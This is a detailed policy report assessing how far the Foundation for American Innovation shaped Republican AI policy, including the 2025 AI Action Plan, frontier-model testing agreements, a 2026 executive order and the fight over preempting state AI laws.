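# The Foundation for American Innovation's influence on Republican AI policy

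## What is FAI, and who from it has worked in government?

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a center-right think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on technology policy. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later became Lincoln Network, and relaunched under its present name in 2023. Its staff write about artificial intelligence, energy, telecommunications, science funding and how government is run. FAI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it can do only limited lobbying. In March 2026 it launched a separate affiliate, FAI Action, to advocate for energy and AI legislation (FAI, 2026).

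FAI matters to Republican AI policy partly because of who has served there. Michael Kratsios, a former board member, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the writing of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. FAI says the plan reflects several of its staff's recommendations. In FAI's *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2025), its president, Zach Graves, described the organization as becoming "the center-right's primary vehicle for shaping America's techno-industrial future."

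### Money and donors

FAI took in just over $500,000 in its first operating year, $5 million in 2024 and around $20 million in 2025, according to *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). The 2025 figure is preliminary and unaudited. By the end of that year, FAI had more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows, who hold an FAI title but usually have their main job elsewhere.

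Foundations and other nonprofits supplied 56 percent of FAI's 2025 funding, industry and venture capital 31 percent, and individuals 13 percent. Industry and venture capital thus provided roughly $6 million of the $20 million in revenue, more than FAI's entire income the year before. More than 150 donors gave, and the median gift was $25,000 while the average was $145,000, so a fairly small number of large gifts made up much of the total.

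Several of the donors have a direct stake in how Washington treats AI. FAI's list of corporate supporters and event sponsors includes the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups and has campaigned against much AI regulation. Its foundation donors include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. These donors want different things from government, so the list does not point to a single donor agenda. The list also gives no amounts or dates, and does not separate companies that sponsored an event from those that support FAI's work more generally. FAI refuses gifts from foreign governments and from entities with substantial ties to countries that the US classes as adversaries, including China.

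### What would count as influence

FAI's "open voice" policy lets employees endorse positions and contradict one another in public, provided they stay within the organization's mission and values. FAI itself generally takes no position. In FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2025* (2025), Graves told supporters that a growing team meant a broader range of views, and that FAI welcomed the debate.

This makes FAI's influence hard to measure. If an agency adopts a policy that one fellow recommended and another opposed, FAI has both won and lost. Each of FAI's six quarterly letters from early 2025 to mid-2026 has a passage about progress on policies its scholars worked on, but none has a matching passage about setbacks. A claim about a named person and a named document is therefore much easier to test than a claim about FAI as a whole.

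The evidence also falls into four grades of strength. The weakest is access, which means contact with officials through jobs, boards, briefings, testimony or events. For example, the energy secretary and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission spoke at FAI's 2025 gala. A match is a policy that resembles what FAI had recommended, whether or not FAI influenced it. The Action Plan's support for stronger export controls on AI chips is a match, since Sam Hammond, FAI's chief economist, had argued for such controls earlier that year.

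A contribution is traceable if a record ties FAI's work to the policy, such as a draft, a named author or an official's statement. When Utah passed a law in 2025 to make air permits more flexible, state representative Tyler Clancy thanked FAI's Thomas Hochman by name for his help, according to FAI's letter for the first quarter of 2025. Counterfactual effect, a difference in policy that would not have come about without FAI, is the hardest grade to reach. In its third-quarter letter that year, FAI credits its energy team with helping to secure $1 billion for the Energy Department's loan office, which the original House text would have all but defunded. Showing a counterfactual effect there would require evidence that Congress would have left the money out without FAI's work.

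### Kratsios, Ball and Bulazel

Kratsios is the most senior official with past ties to FAI. He was on its board from 2023 to 2025, according to his nomination questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee. His main job in those years was at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He was managing director there, the title FAI gave when it announced his appointment to the board.

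Kratsios had already worked in government when FAI recruited him. He moved from Thiel Capital, the investor Peter Thiel's firm, to the White House in 2017 and became chief technology officer of the United States in 2019. In 2020 and 2021 he was also acting head of research and engineering at the Pentagon. While at the White House, he spoke at a September 2018 conference held by Lincoln Network, as FAI was then called. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director in early 2025, after Graves had led a coalition letter supporting him. He still held the post in November 2026, when *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) disputed his account of American research.

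As a board member, Kratsios knew FAI's leaders and thought well enough of the organization to help govern it. They very likely had an easier time reaching him than most think tanks did. But his board seat is not evidence that any particular OSTP policy came from FAI. Board members oversee an organization and seldom write its research, and none of the publications Kratsios listed for the Senate appeared under FAI's name. Scale AI, where he worked full time for about four years, may have influenced his decisions more. He had also published on the need for a national AI strategy in 2019, well before he had any role at FAI.

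Dean Ball writes *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter on AI policy. Before he entered government, he was simultaneously a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and a non-resident fellow at FAI. The Federation of American Scientists' undated profile *Dean Ball* lists both affiliations, as does the biography accompanying From the New World's podcast episode *Dean Ball DEI Comes for AI in Texas*, from about January 2025. In its letter for the first quarter of 2025, FAI counted his articles and a television appearance among its output.

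Ball then became OSTP's senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology. According to his own *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan. The plan came out on July 23, 2025, and on August 11 FAI announced that he was joining as a senior fellow. *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) lists several of his earlier employers but not FAI. Only a remark by Graves, who was glad to have Ball "rejoin the team," indicates his earlier tie to FAI.

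Ball already had an FAI title when he went into the White House, and he returned to FAI after working on the strategy at OSTP. A reader of that announcement could easily miss this and assume FAI had first hired him out of government, in which case his FAI job could not have affected what he wrote there. Ball is a closer link to policy than Kratsios's board seat, because he did the drafting.

It remains a link to Ball more than to FAI. When Ball joined OSTP, he had a research post at Mercatus as well as his FAI title, and in the August announcement Graves did not claim to have helped him get the White House job. While he was a senior fellow at FAI, Ball was also a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, the large conservative think tank; a policy fellow at Fathom, which works on AI governance; and a visiting lecturer at Yale Law School. Any of these institutions could also list him as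 one of its people. Under the open voice policy, his opinions were never FAI's official ones.

In June 2026 OpenAI hired Ball as head of strategic futures, leading a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). He kept a non-resident fellowship at FAI, and *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, lists both positions. The FAI quarterly letter that reported his move also described five policy developments as in line with arguments or proposals Ball had made. OpenAI, which FAI lists as a supporter, therefore now employs the fellow FAI credits with a good part of its recent record. This affects how independent his later advice should be considered, but not the Action Plan, which he worked on a year earlier.

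Alexei Bulazel's career looks more like Kratsios's. He was a director on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy, before becoming a senior adviser at FAI in the third quarter of 2023, according to FAI's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q3 2023* (2023). He has since returned to the White House as a special assistant to the president and the NSC's senior director for cyber. FAI lists him under those titles as a speaker for its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, the current name of its training program for policy staff.

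Before joining the second Trump administration, one of these three men was an FAI board member, one a non-resident fellow and one an adviser. Judging by those titles, none was on its full-time research staff. Kratsios and Bulazel had both worked in the White House before they joined FAI, so FAI did not introduce them to government. Careers like these could occur even if FAI had never changed an official's mind, because administrations hire people who already agree with them and think tanks like to sign up people who may hold office again.

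### The fellowships

FAI also trains people who work in or near government. It launched the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship in the summer of 2025 with 20 participants from think tanks, government, industry and academia. The first round lasted six weeks and ended with a party on July 25, two days after the Action Plan came out. Later rounds run for eight weeks. Fellows keep their jobs and spend two to four hours a week on lunches, dinners and reading. They also go on a weekend retreat and write a two-page policy memo with a mentor's help. FAI pays for the meals and the retreat, and offers a $1,500 stipend to fellows whose employers' ethics rules permit it.

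In the autumn of 2025, FAI told supporters that two of its first fellows had taken AI jobs at the White House. It did not name them, and it is the only source for the claim. The roster on the page for FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* neither confirms nor refutes it. FAI had announced a cohort of 20 for summer 2025, but the roster lists only 18 people, none with a White House job. The two missing fellows may be the ones who went to the White House, or those two may be listed under the jobs they held as fellows. FAI does not seem to update the titles. For example, the roster still lists Emerson Alden, a fellow in the winter of 2026, as an FAI research intern, while FAI's letter for the second quarter of 2026 calls Alden a research fellow.

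One person on the roster, winter 2026 fellow Michael Showalter, is listed with a White House title, senior counselor in the Executive Office of the President. He cannot be one of the two in FAI's claim, because FAI made it before his cohort began. If the roster gives fellows' titles at the time of the fellowship, he already had the job when he took the course.

Of the 38 people on the roster from the first two cohorts, 15 have congressional jobs, nine with individual members, all Republicans, and six with committees. Three worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, including its general counsel, Robert Smith. The 15 range in seniority from an intern and a legislative correspondent to three counsels, including Smith, and one legislative director. Six more fellows worked for federal bodies outside Congress: the State Department, the Army, the Energy Department's research agency ARPA-E, the Federal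 Reserve, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and, in Showalter's case, the Executive Office of the President.

Most of this is contact with people who already had their posts, so the fellows shouldn't be called FAI placements. But FAI does want to place people. *FAI AI Team*, a page on which the AI safety training program MATS describes projects for its trainees, lists the development and "rapid placement" of center-right AI talent among the team's areas of work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people for technology policy jobs, uses a more direct method: it pays fellows' salaries while they work inside government. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, besides others in the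 executive branch. Horizon fellows can draft bills as part of their daily work, while FAI fellows hear from experts over lunch and return to employers who may or may not care what the experts said.

The lunches can still matter because they give FAI several weeks with staff who will handle AI bills and agency rules, and a say in which experts those staff hear first. The speakers for the winter 2027 round include Hammond, now FAI's director of super intelligence, and Bulazel, a serving White House official and former FAI adviser. The class is open to congressional staff and executive branch officials, and meets at FAI's office on Capitol Hill, within walking distance of the Senate.

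A second program, the AI Policy Leadership Network, reaches further into government. It began in the first half of 2026 with almost 40 members from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry. FAI runs it with Horizon and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works on defense and foreign policy. Members have traveled to San Francisco to meet leaders in AI development, and the program includes off-the-record dinners in Washington with senior AI policy officials and experts. FAI has not named the members in its letters, and because three organizations run the program, it would be hard to attribute any effect on members' later work to any one of them.

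## How much of the administration's AI policy came from FAI?

FAI recommended a good deal of what later appeared in the AI Action Plan, and the plan's main drafter had been an FAI fellow. But many other organizations recommended the same things, so it is hard to credit FAI with much of the plan.

### How OSTP wrote the plan

President Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025. On February 6, OSTP asked the public for comments, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* (2025), a page from the federal office that collected them. A little over 10,000 came in. Ball's release-day post, Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, lists the plan's official authors as Kratsios, White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser.

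Shortly after leaving the White House, Ball said in Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he "personally held the pen" for the vast majority of the process. Whoever holds the pen decides how to handle conflicting comments from agencies. He estimated that by late April the draft was about 75 percent similar to the version released in July.

He spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree to the plan. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks and partly to keep officials from commenting on other agencies' passages. This meant conducting roughly 20 to 40 small negotiations at once. White House offices saw the whole draft about a month before release, and the agencies saw it just before release.

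Outsiders therefore had few openings after April. An organization's ideas most likely got into the plan through the public comments, through officials it already knew, or through what Ball had read and written before he took the job. Ball said he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House, and that people need to arrive there with "ideas fully baked." Since he was an FAI fellow at the time, this is probably the best argument that FAI had some part in the plan. But Mercatus has at least as good a claim to that research, and Ball did not credit FAI in the interview. He did say that a small share of the public comments were extremely useful, such as those on power for data centers, but he did not name who wrote them.

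### FAI's submission and the final text

Hammond wrote *Developing an AI Action Plan*, FAI's response to the call for comments. The day after the AI Action Plan came out, he described in FAI's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) where it followed his or his colleagues' advice.

Other groups' submissions show how unusual FAI's requests were. The Institute for Progress (2025), or IFP, a Washington innovation-policy think tank, answered the same call. Just Security, a website on law and national security, summarized the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and several others. The table compares these submissions with the plan's text, as reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is the law behind most federal environmental reviews, and a "categorical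 exclusion" exempts a type of project from a full review.

| Subject | FAI's request | The plan's wording | Who else asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Control Nvidia's H20 and B20 chips; study ways to verify where chips are; expand enforcement | "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features"; more monitoring abroad; new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment | IFP on the H20, chip location and enforcement; Anthropic and CNAS on smuggling |
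| Environmental permitting | NEPA categorical exclusions for data centers and their power sources; national security exemptions from several laws | "Establish new Categorical Exclusions under NEPA" for data centers; faster permits under other laws | IFP on categorical exclusions; OpenAI and CNAS on partial NEPA exemptions |
| Federal land | "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of 5 gigawatts or more | "Make Federal lands available for data center construction" | IFP for the same zones; OpenAI and CNAS for special zones |
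| Scientific data and labs | Robotic labs; bigger national data repositories; strict data-sharing rules for grants | "invest in automated cloud-enabled labs"; disclosure of some datasets used in AI research | Google, MITRE and the Center for Data Innovation on access to datasets |
| Oversight of frontier AI companies | Voluntary government testing, plus mandatory disclosures by developers | Testing "in partnership with frontier AI developers" | IFP, Anthropic and OpenAI on a government testing body |

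Science is FAI's best case among these five. Hammond asked for robotic labs and for grants to Focused Research Organizations, teams set up outside universities to solve one scientific problem. Both ideas are in the plan, and IFP asked for neither in its submission. But Hammond presented the labs as an addition to an AI program the Energy Department already had.

On two other subjects, FAI has claimed more than the plan's text supports. In its letter for the third quarter of 2025, FAI listed "bolstering export controls on advanced AI chips" among its recommendations reflected in the plan. Ball, who wrote the plan's passage on export controls, said in the Statecraft interview that the plan has nothing specific about which AI chips to control, only about enforcing whatever controls exist. Hammond had wanted the H20 controlled, but the administration lifted its ban on H20 sales to China the same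 month it published the plan.

The letter also listed stronger oversight of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. The plan includes the voluntary testing Hammond had asked for, to be done by the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hammond had also asked for a legal requirement that developers report to the government on their most advanced models, but the plan does not include one. He noted this gap after the release, writing that AI companies' ability to omit or delay sharing relevant information "shouldn't even be an option."

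The closest match, which FAI left out of its letter, is on help for workers who may lose their jobs to AI. Hammond had asked the Labor Department for guidance making clear that workers at high risk of this qualify for existing federal help for dislocated workers. He also wanted short AI courses through the states' "rapid response" programs for layoffs, and retraining pilots under the same workforce law. The plan includes guidance on identifying dislocated workers in sectors that AI is changing, guidance on using Rapid Response funds to train workers at risk, and pilots under that law. A combination this specific is harder to attribute to chance than a general call for more data centers. But Labor Department staff would also have known these tools, and Ball's process gave them a chance to revise the passage. In his post about the plan, Hammond connected its retraining measures to Vice President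 Vance's "worker-first" approach and did not mention his own proposals.

Many of FAI's requests did not make it into the plan:

- controls on the H20 and B20, and on Chinese companies' use of restricted chips through foreign cloud services
- a certification program for chip distributors, and rewards for people who report smuggling
- mandatory disclosures by frontier developers, and use of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to get information from them
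- a round-the-clock center for monitoring AI developments, under the National Security Council
- a "Data Center Czar"
- a defense of AI companies' right to train on copyrighted material
- a review of how AI could enable mass surveillance, which Hammond called the major omission from the plan's section on free speech

Several of these would have put new duties on AI developers or chip companies, and Google had opposed mandatory disclosures that could reveal trade secrets in its own submission. If FAI had unusual influence over OSTP, some of its requests that large companies disliked should have survived. Most of those that did survive were ones that industry also wanted or could easily accept.

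### Federal land

FAI told supporters that the plan reflected its recommendation to open federal land to large AI clusters. This is the easiest of FAI's claims to test, because Ball has explained what he thought of the idea. The government had already adopted that policy under President Biden, who signed an order on AI infrastructure that Ball described as 30 pages "all about federal land." Hammond asked Trump to replace that order with a similar one that dropped the clean energy requirements and created Special Compute Zones. IFP asked for zones with the same name and the same 5-gigawatt minimum, and explained in more detail how they would work.

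If Hammond had never sent his submission, OSTP would still have had Biden's order, IFP's proposal, and the requests from OpenAI and CNAS for special zones. The plan would very probably have contained the same line about federal land. FAI may have helped a little by adding to the number of groups asking, since officials tend to feel safer with an idea that many people support. But an effect that small would be almost impossible to detect, and every other group that asked could claim it too.

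FAI's claim to success on federal land is weaker still because Ball, its own former fellow, deliberately played the policy down. He did not think a shortage of land was holding data centers back, and he disliked the idea of the federal government as their landlord. He said that the plan put somewhat less emphasis on federal land than Biden had, and that he was "very happy that we turned down the volume on that." He was "more okay with" IFP's version, which would have required better security from companies in return for the land. His interviewer works at IFP, so this may have been partly politeness.

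### The testing agreements and the plan's progress

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. In its letter for the second quarter of 2026, FAI wrote that this "delivers on what Dean [Ball] urged" when he called for such agreements with every major developer. FAI gave no title or date for that call. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) fits best among the articles in FAI's list of recent commentary, but it appeared on the legal website Lawfare the same day as the announcement. It cannot have prompted agreements that CAISI and the companies had already negotiated. Ball and the law scholar Kevin Frazier also wrote in the article that the leading companies were already giving CAISI their models for voluntary testing.

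Ball may have made the same argument earlier, but the policy predates his time in government. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI's predecessor announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under Biden. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. Ball's contribution can be traced to the agreements through the plan, which he drafted as a White House official, not through FAI.

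The agreements are also among the more concrete results of the plan so far. The plan has more than 90 recommendations, and no agency has to follow them. Ball called it a "should" document and said that carrying it out would be harder than writing it. He estimated that OSTP had only 25 or 30 staff when he left, compared with the 150 or so he had heard it had under Biden.

Some agencies acted quickly. On September 8, 2025, the Energy Department invited proposals for AI data centers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a use of federal land consistent with the plan. Later that month, OSTP (2025) asked the public which federal rules were holding back AI, which was the first action listed in the plan but only an early step toward cutting those rules. In January 2026, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) held a hearing on the plan with Kratsios and asked him, among other things,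 what challenges agencies might face in carrying it out and how Congress could help. These steps cover only a small part of the plan, and FAI can claim less credit for the recommendations that agencies have not acted on.

### The June 2026 order on sharing models

FAI's other large claim for 2026 concerns *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. The order calls for a voluntary program in which developers let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It bars using the section that sets up the program to create a mandatory licensing system. FAI wrote that this "reflects the case Dean has made" for voluntary testing instead of an "FDA for AI," a regulator that would have to approve each model.

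The timing makes FAI's influence more plausible here. Ball and Frazier published their article four weeks before the signing and proposed much the same thing, a voluntary test of two or three weeks before general release. But they were responding to a New York Times report that the White House was already considering a review system for new models. They argued that the president probably could not force companies to take part and did not need to.

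The White House had changed its mind because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release for being so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. Concern about Mythos triggered the order, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The lawyer Tannenbaum (2026) noted in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* that the order also followed months of reported debate inside the administration.

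Industry was also trying to shape the details. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had invited top AI executives in late May and seemed ready to sign, then abruptly postponed the order. The final 30 days looks more like a compromise between 14 and 90 than something the White House took from Ball and Frazier.

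Ball and Frazier also wanted CAISI to run the tests, but the order gives the main roles to other agencies. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, and the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the design of the program. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, and BGR notes that the May draft did not give it even that.

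The biggest problem with FAI's claim is that Ball does not think the order did what he wanted. In a June essay quoted in SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* (2026), he called the program a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" and said he had argued this when Trump signed the order. As evidence, he cited the administration's decision to revoke public access to Anthropic's latest model and its request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of users. He agreed that the risks were real, but warned that this approach could break the AI industry within three to six months. The order's text matches his proposal, but FAI credited his case against licensing for an order that he regarded as licensing in practice.

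### How FAI words its claims

The claims about the plan, the agreements and the order all come from the "impact" passages in FAI's quarterly letters. The passages for the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 together contain 30 entries. In most, FAI describes something the government did and then notes that one of its scholars had argued for it. The usual phrases are "reflects," "align with," "in line with" and "consistent with," which describe a match but don't show that an official read FAI's work.

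In six entries FAI claims to have done something itself:

- its energy team used a coalition to save tax credits for nuclear, geothermal and other steady power sources in the 2025 budget bill
- the same team helped to secure the $1 billion for the Energy Department's loan office
- two of its scholars contributed to the introduction of the FREEDOM Act, a Senate bill on energy permits
- a staff member testified and lined up supporters in the successful effort to end New Jersey's moratorium on nuclear power
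- its work on permitting dashboards helped lead Tennessee and New Jersey to adopt large parts of its design
- a research fellow gave technical help on a House bill against the copying of American AI models

These are still FAI's own accounts, but an outsider could check them by asking the bill's sponsors or reading the state's hearing records. All six concern Congress or state governments, not the administration's AI policy.

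The closest to an exception is a 2025 entry in which FAI wrote that key elements of its proposed NEPA reforms "were taken up" in Trump's order on data center permits. That wording is stronger than "reflects," but FAI did not name any official or draft. It may have done more than it can say publicly, since officials do not always want outside groups to advertise their help. Still, FAI readily describes its direct work on bills and state laws, and it has described nothing similar for the Action Plan, the testing agreements or the June order.

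## Did FAI shape what Congress did, and the fight over state AI laws?

FAI has a better claim to influence in Congress than over the AI Action Plan. One of its fellows worked on a bill that a House committee approved unanimously, and a prominent draft AI bill repeats, almost word for word, part of a definition Ball wrote. But a committee vote and a draft are early steps. Congress twice refused in 2025 to act on the largest question, whether federal law should override state AI laws, and still had not passed anything on it by early December 2026.

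### Testimony and help with bills

Hammond testified to the House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology in the third quarter of 2025. According to FAI's letter for that quarter, he described how fast frontier AI was advancing and warned that the government had to move quickly to monitor what the systems can do, secure computing resources and adapt its own institutions. The letter also lists the policies FAI's scholars had worked on that made progress that quarter, but none is a bill or an oversight letter that came out of the hearing. This evidence shows that FAI had access to Congress, but not that the testimony influenced what Congress did.

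Daniel King, a research fellow who joined FAI the same quarter, did more direct work, giving "technical assistance" on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. The bill targets unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of someone else's model to copy its abilities cheaply. Drayson repeats the claim in *Updates from the AI Team*, an FAI newsletter post, without explaining what King did. Technical assistance can mean anything from drafting a section to checking that a definition makes sense.

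The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously to advance the bill, the latest step FAI reports. Since no committee member voted against it, the bill would probably have advanced without King. It would also protect American AI developers, several of which support FAI, so they probably raised few objections with the committee.

King had also recommended that the Labor Department give priority to training workers in the trades needed to build data centers and their power supply. In its report on the 2027 labor spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee later encouraged the department to favor training partnerships and apprenticeships for "AI infrastructure trades," and asked for an update the next year. Such reports are not law, but agencies tend to follow them because the same committee decides their next budget. Drayson wrote that the committee "picked up Daniel's recommendation."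 FAI was more cautious in its quarterly letter and did not claim that the committee had used King's work.

FAI knows this part of Congress well. In early 2026 it published *The Appropriations Playbook*, a guide to getting proposals into spending bills. King has also worked at the state level. According to FAI's letter for the first quarter of 2026, he and his colleague Sam Roland testified to a Wisconsin Assembly committee on choosing sites for data centers, then began helping legislators there with a bill on how to divide the grid costs of very large electricity users.

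FAI's most visible effort in Congress concerned biology. In the second quarter of 2026, Graves, Ball and senior fellow Josh Wentzel led an open letter in favor of mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Such a rule would require companies that make genetic material to check orders for dangerous sequences and keep records. The signatories, who included the chief executives of major AI labs, warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons, and asked Congress to act before its session ended.

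Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had already introduced a bill on the subject, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in the first quarter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. Wentzel had been working on screening proposals, but he joined FAI only that quarter, and FAI did not claim that he had helped write Cotton's bill. FAI's contribution was to get competing companies to ask publicly for the same regulation, which makes it easier for a Republican senator to argue that industry can accept it. Congress had not passed the bill when the signers made their appeal. Like the model theft bill, it will expire unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

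### Two failed attempts in Congress

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law that specifically targets AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. On June 5, the Senate Commerce Committee released a version that tied the restriction to federal funding instead of banning the laws outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, warned in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) that the proposal could eliminate a wide range of state laws without putting federal rules in their place.

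The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about losing state protections for children and artists, led the amendment to strike it. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, blamed its defeat on serious drafting flaws and Senator Ted Cruz's efforts to make it fit the special rules for budget bills. Those flaws mattered, but the margin also shows how little support the idea had among Republicans once they had to vote on it alone.

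Other conservatives objected on principle. *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act hides a big ugly AI betrayal*, a commentary in The Blaze, called the moratorium unconstitutional and unwise, and argued that local governments are closer to the people and often better placed to protect them. On this view, Republicans who defend states' rights on other issues had no good reason to give them up for AI companies.

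Ball, FAI's best-known supporter of preemption, was working at the White House when the Senate voted, so he was not speaking for himself or as an FAI fellow. FAI's letter for that quarter does not mention the vote. The defeat was a setback for preemption, which Ball favored, but not for FAI as a whole.

Ball returned to the subject soon after he left government, proposing a narrower bargain in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Large AI developers would have to publish certain information about safety and the intended behavior of their models, and in return states would hold off on some kinds of AI law for three years. By then he was back at FAI, which put the proposal on its own website, where it is dated October 2, 2025.

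Ball was not confident that his proposal would pass, and wrote that his doubts about the politics of preemption had "only grown" since he left the White House. He also agreed with Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, that preemption works best where there is already a consensus on how to regulate something, and that there is none for AI. His proposal included mandatory disclosures by frontier developers, which brought it closer to Hammond's position on that subject than the Action Plan had been.

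Republicans in Congress tried again on November 20, this time through the annual defense bill. Four days later, Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that the Republicans had not made the text public, so outsiders could not tell whether it resembled Ball's compromise or the moratorium. By early December the attempt had failed.

The White House then prepared to act alone, which angered some of Trump's most loyal supporters. The Institute for Family Studies' *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025) describes how hard-right podcasters, who rarely criticize Trump, turned against the plan. An earlier leaked draft would have given Sacks, a venture capitalist, enormous influence over AI policy.

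### The executive order, the framework and Colorado

Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws, so Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he told Sacks and Kratsios to draft legislation for a national framework. The order was only a partial victory for supporters of preemption, because the state laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them.

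The White House published its framework for Congress in March 2026, and Hammond welcomed it in an article titled "The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress." He supported the administration at this stage, but praise after publication is not evidence that he helped shape the framework. Kratsios's formal role in the work also does not show that FAI contributed to it.

FAI's staff do not support every national framework. Hammond and research fellow Blaine Dillingham titled their article on Blackburn's rival bill "The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster." The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists that bill among the broader attempts to set national AI rules, and notes that few AI bills have moved toward becoming law. The bill Hammond and Dillingham opposed stalled, but so did bills that people at FAI liked.

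Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over a state law against "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unfair treatment from the use of AI in decisions such as hiring or lending. The Justice Department intervened to help block the law, the first time it had tried to invalidate a state AI law. In its letter for the second quarter of 2026, FAI wrote that the intervention "follows" Ball's argument that the department should challenge the most clearly unconstitutional state laws, with Colorado's as his leading example.

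The department's intervention matched Ball's argument, but it had a more obvious reason to act. Trump had ordered it to challenge state AI laws, and his December order cited Colorado's as an example of what was wrong with them. xAI had also already brought the case, so the department did not need Ball's writing to find a target. FAI does not say when Ball made the argument or whether anyone at the department read it. The department would very likely have intervened even if he had never written about Colorado.

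Colorado has since replaced the law with SB 189, which Bullock (2026) describes in *Congress Should Do Something* as less onerous and friendlier to business. The new law is closer to what Ball wanted, but the state legislature made the change.

### Is the Great American AI Act modeled on Ball's proposal?

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would combine federal oversight of frontier developers with three years of preemption, and it also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research. FAI told supporters that the draft was "structured like" Ball's proposal. Both texts are public, so readers can compare them.

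The table compares the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) with the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). The first is a draft bill Ball wrote to go with his proposal.

| Subject | Ball's bill | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | New duties on developers concerning pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health | Any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model |
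| Length of preemption | Three years | Three years |
| What states keep | General laws, and rules on how people use AI | General laws, and rules on AI after its release |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers that spend $1 billion on AI research and development over three years | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Threshold for a catastrophe | More than 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage |
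| Intended behavior of chatbots | Companies with 25 million monthly users publish it, with a section on minors | No such requirement |
| Outside audits | Companies describe any they use | Licensed auditors check large developers |
| Enforcement | Federal Trade Commission | Federal and state attorneys general, with fines of up to $1 million a day |

The basic bargain is the same. Large developers must disclose how they manage the worst risks, and states lose some power over AI development for three years but keep their general laws. Ball had described his disclosure rules as a modest concession in exchange for "three years of state preemption."

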